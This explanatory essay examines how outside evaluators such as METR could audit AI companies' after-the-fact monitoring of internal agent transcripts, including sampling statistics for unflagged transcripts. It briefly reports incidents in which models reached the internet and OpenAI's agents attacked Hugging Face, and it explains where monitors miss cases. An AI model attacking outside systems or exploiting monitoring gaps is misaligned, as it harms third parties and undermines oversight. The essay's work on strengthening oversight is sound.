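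*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about the programs that check their internal agents' transcripts afterwards. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge from this how well the monitoring works. For instance, OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, but this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies report four things, including the share of activity they monitor and the share of invented attacks that reaches a human reviewer. It also recommends making the invented attacks similar to real ones. It doesn't recommend checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts, although the result wouldn't depend on how realistic the invented attacks are.

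Several commitments from 2026 would bring in outsiders. In September, executives of six AI companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks governments and industry to ensure that evaluators have "sufficient access to frontier models", but that access may not let them see what the models did for their users.

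The companies also choose their evaluators, which is a bit like a producing party choosing the opposing lawyer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators may publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

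Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further. In 2025, METR reviewed the company's argument about sabotage risk using drafts and other material that Anthropic shared, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

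This might allow METR to examine unflagged activity, but CNA's report doesn't mention any right to draw a random sample of it. Anthropic's employees are also not allowed to share customer data with the METR team, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). Plans proposed by customers' agents will often contain such data, so this exception could keep METR from reading a sample of the unflagged ones. Plans by Anthropic's internal agents would be easier to share.

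METR's separate investigation of the four security incidents comes closest to having the access an elusion sample would need. The Decoder reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, METR said investigators would need complete transcripts or environments to reconstruct the relevant incidents. Anthropic also agreed to provide transcripts from beyond the period of its own incidents, so METR can examine activity that nobody has already flagged as harmful.

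This outside check helped before METR had read anything. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Only while assembling material for METR did it discover that it had missed other transcripts in which a model had internet access, including those that contained the fourth incident.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review and left about 472 million unflagged. The scan found no other cases of similar or worse severity. If outside evaluators read a random 3,000 of the unflagged transcripts and found none that should have been flagged, they could be 95% confident only that the first stage had missed no more than about 470,000.

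Evaluators would also need a lot of time. If METR's six employees spent five minutes on each of 57,600 unflagged plans, they would need about 20 weeks to produce a guarantee covering a single week of plans. METR could instead let the company's staff do most of the labelling. The company would give METR a fixed list of every plan, METR would choose the random numbers used to draw the sample, and METR's staff would relabel a random part of it without seeing the company's labels. This would prevent the company from choosing which plans to examine, but the guarantee would still depend on thousands of labels that nobody outside the company had checked.
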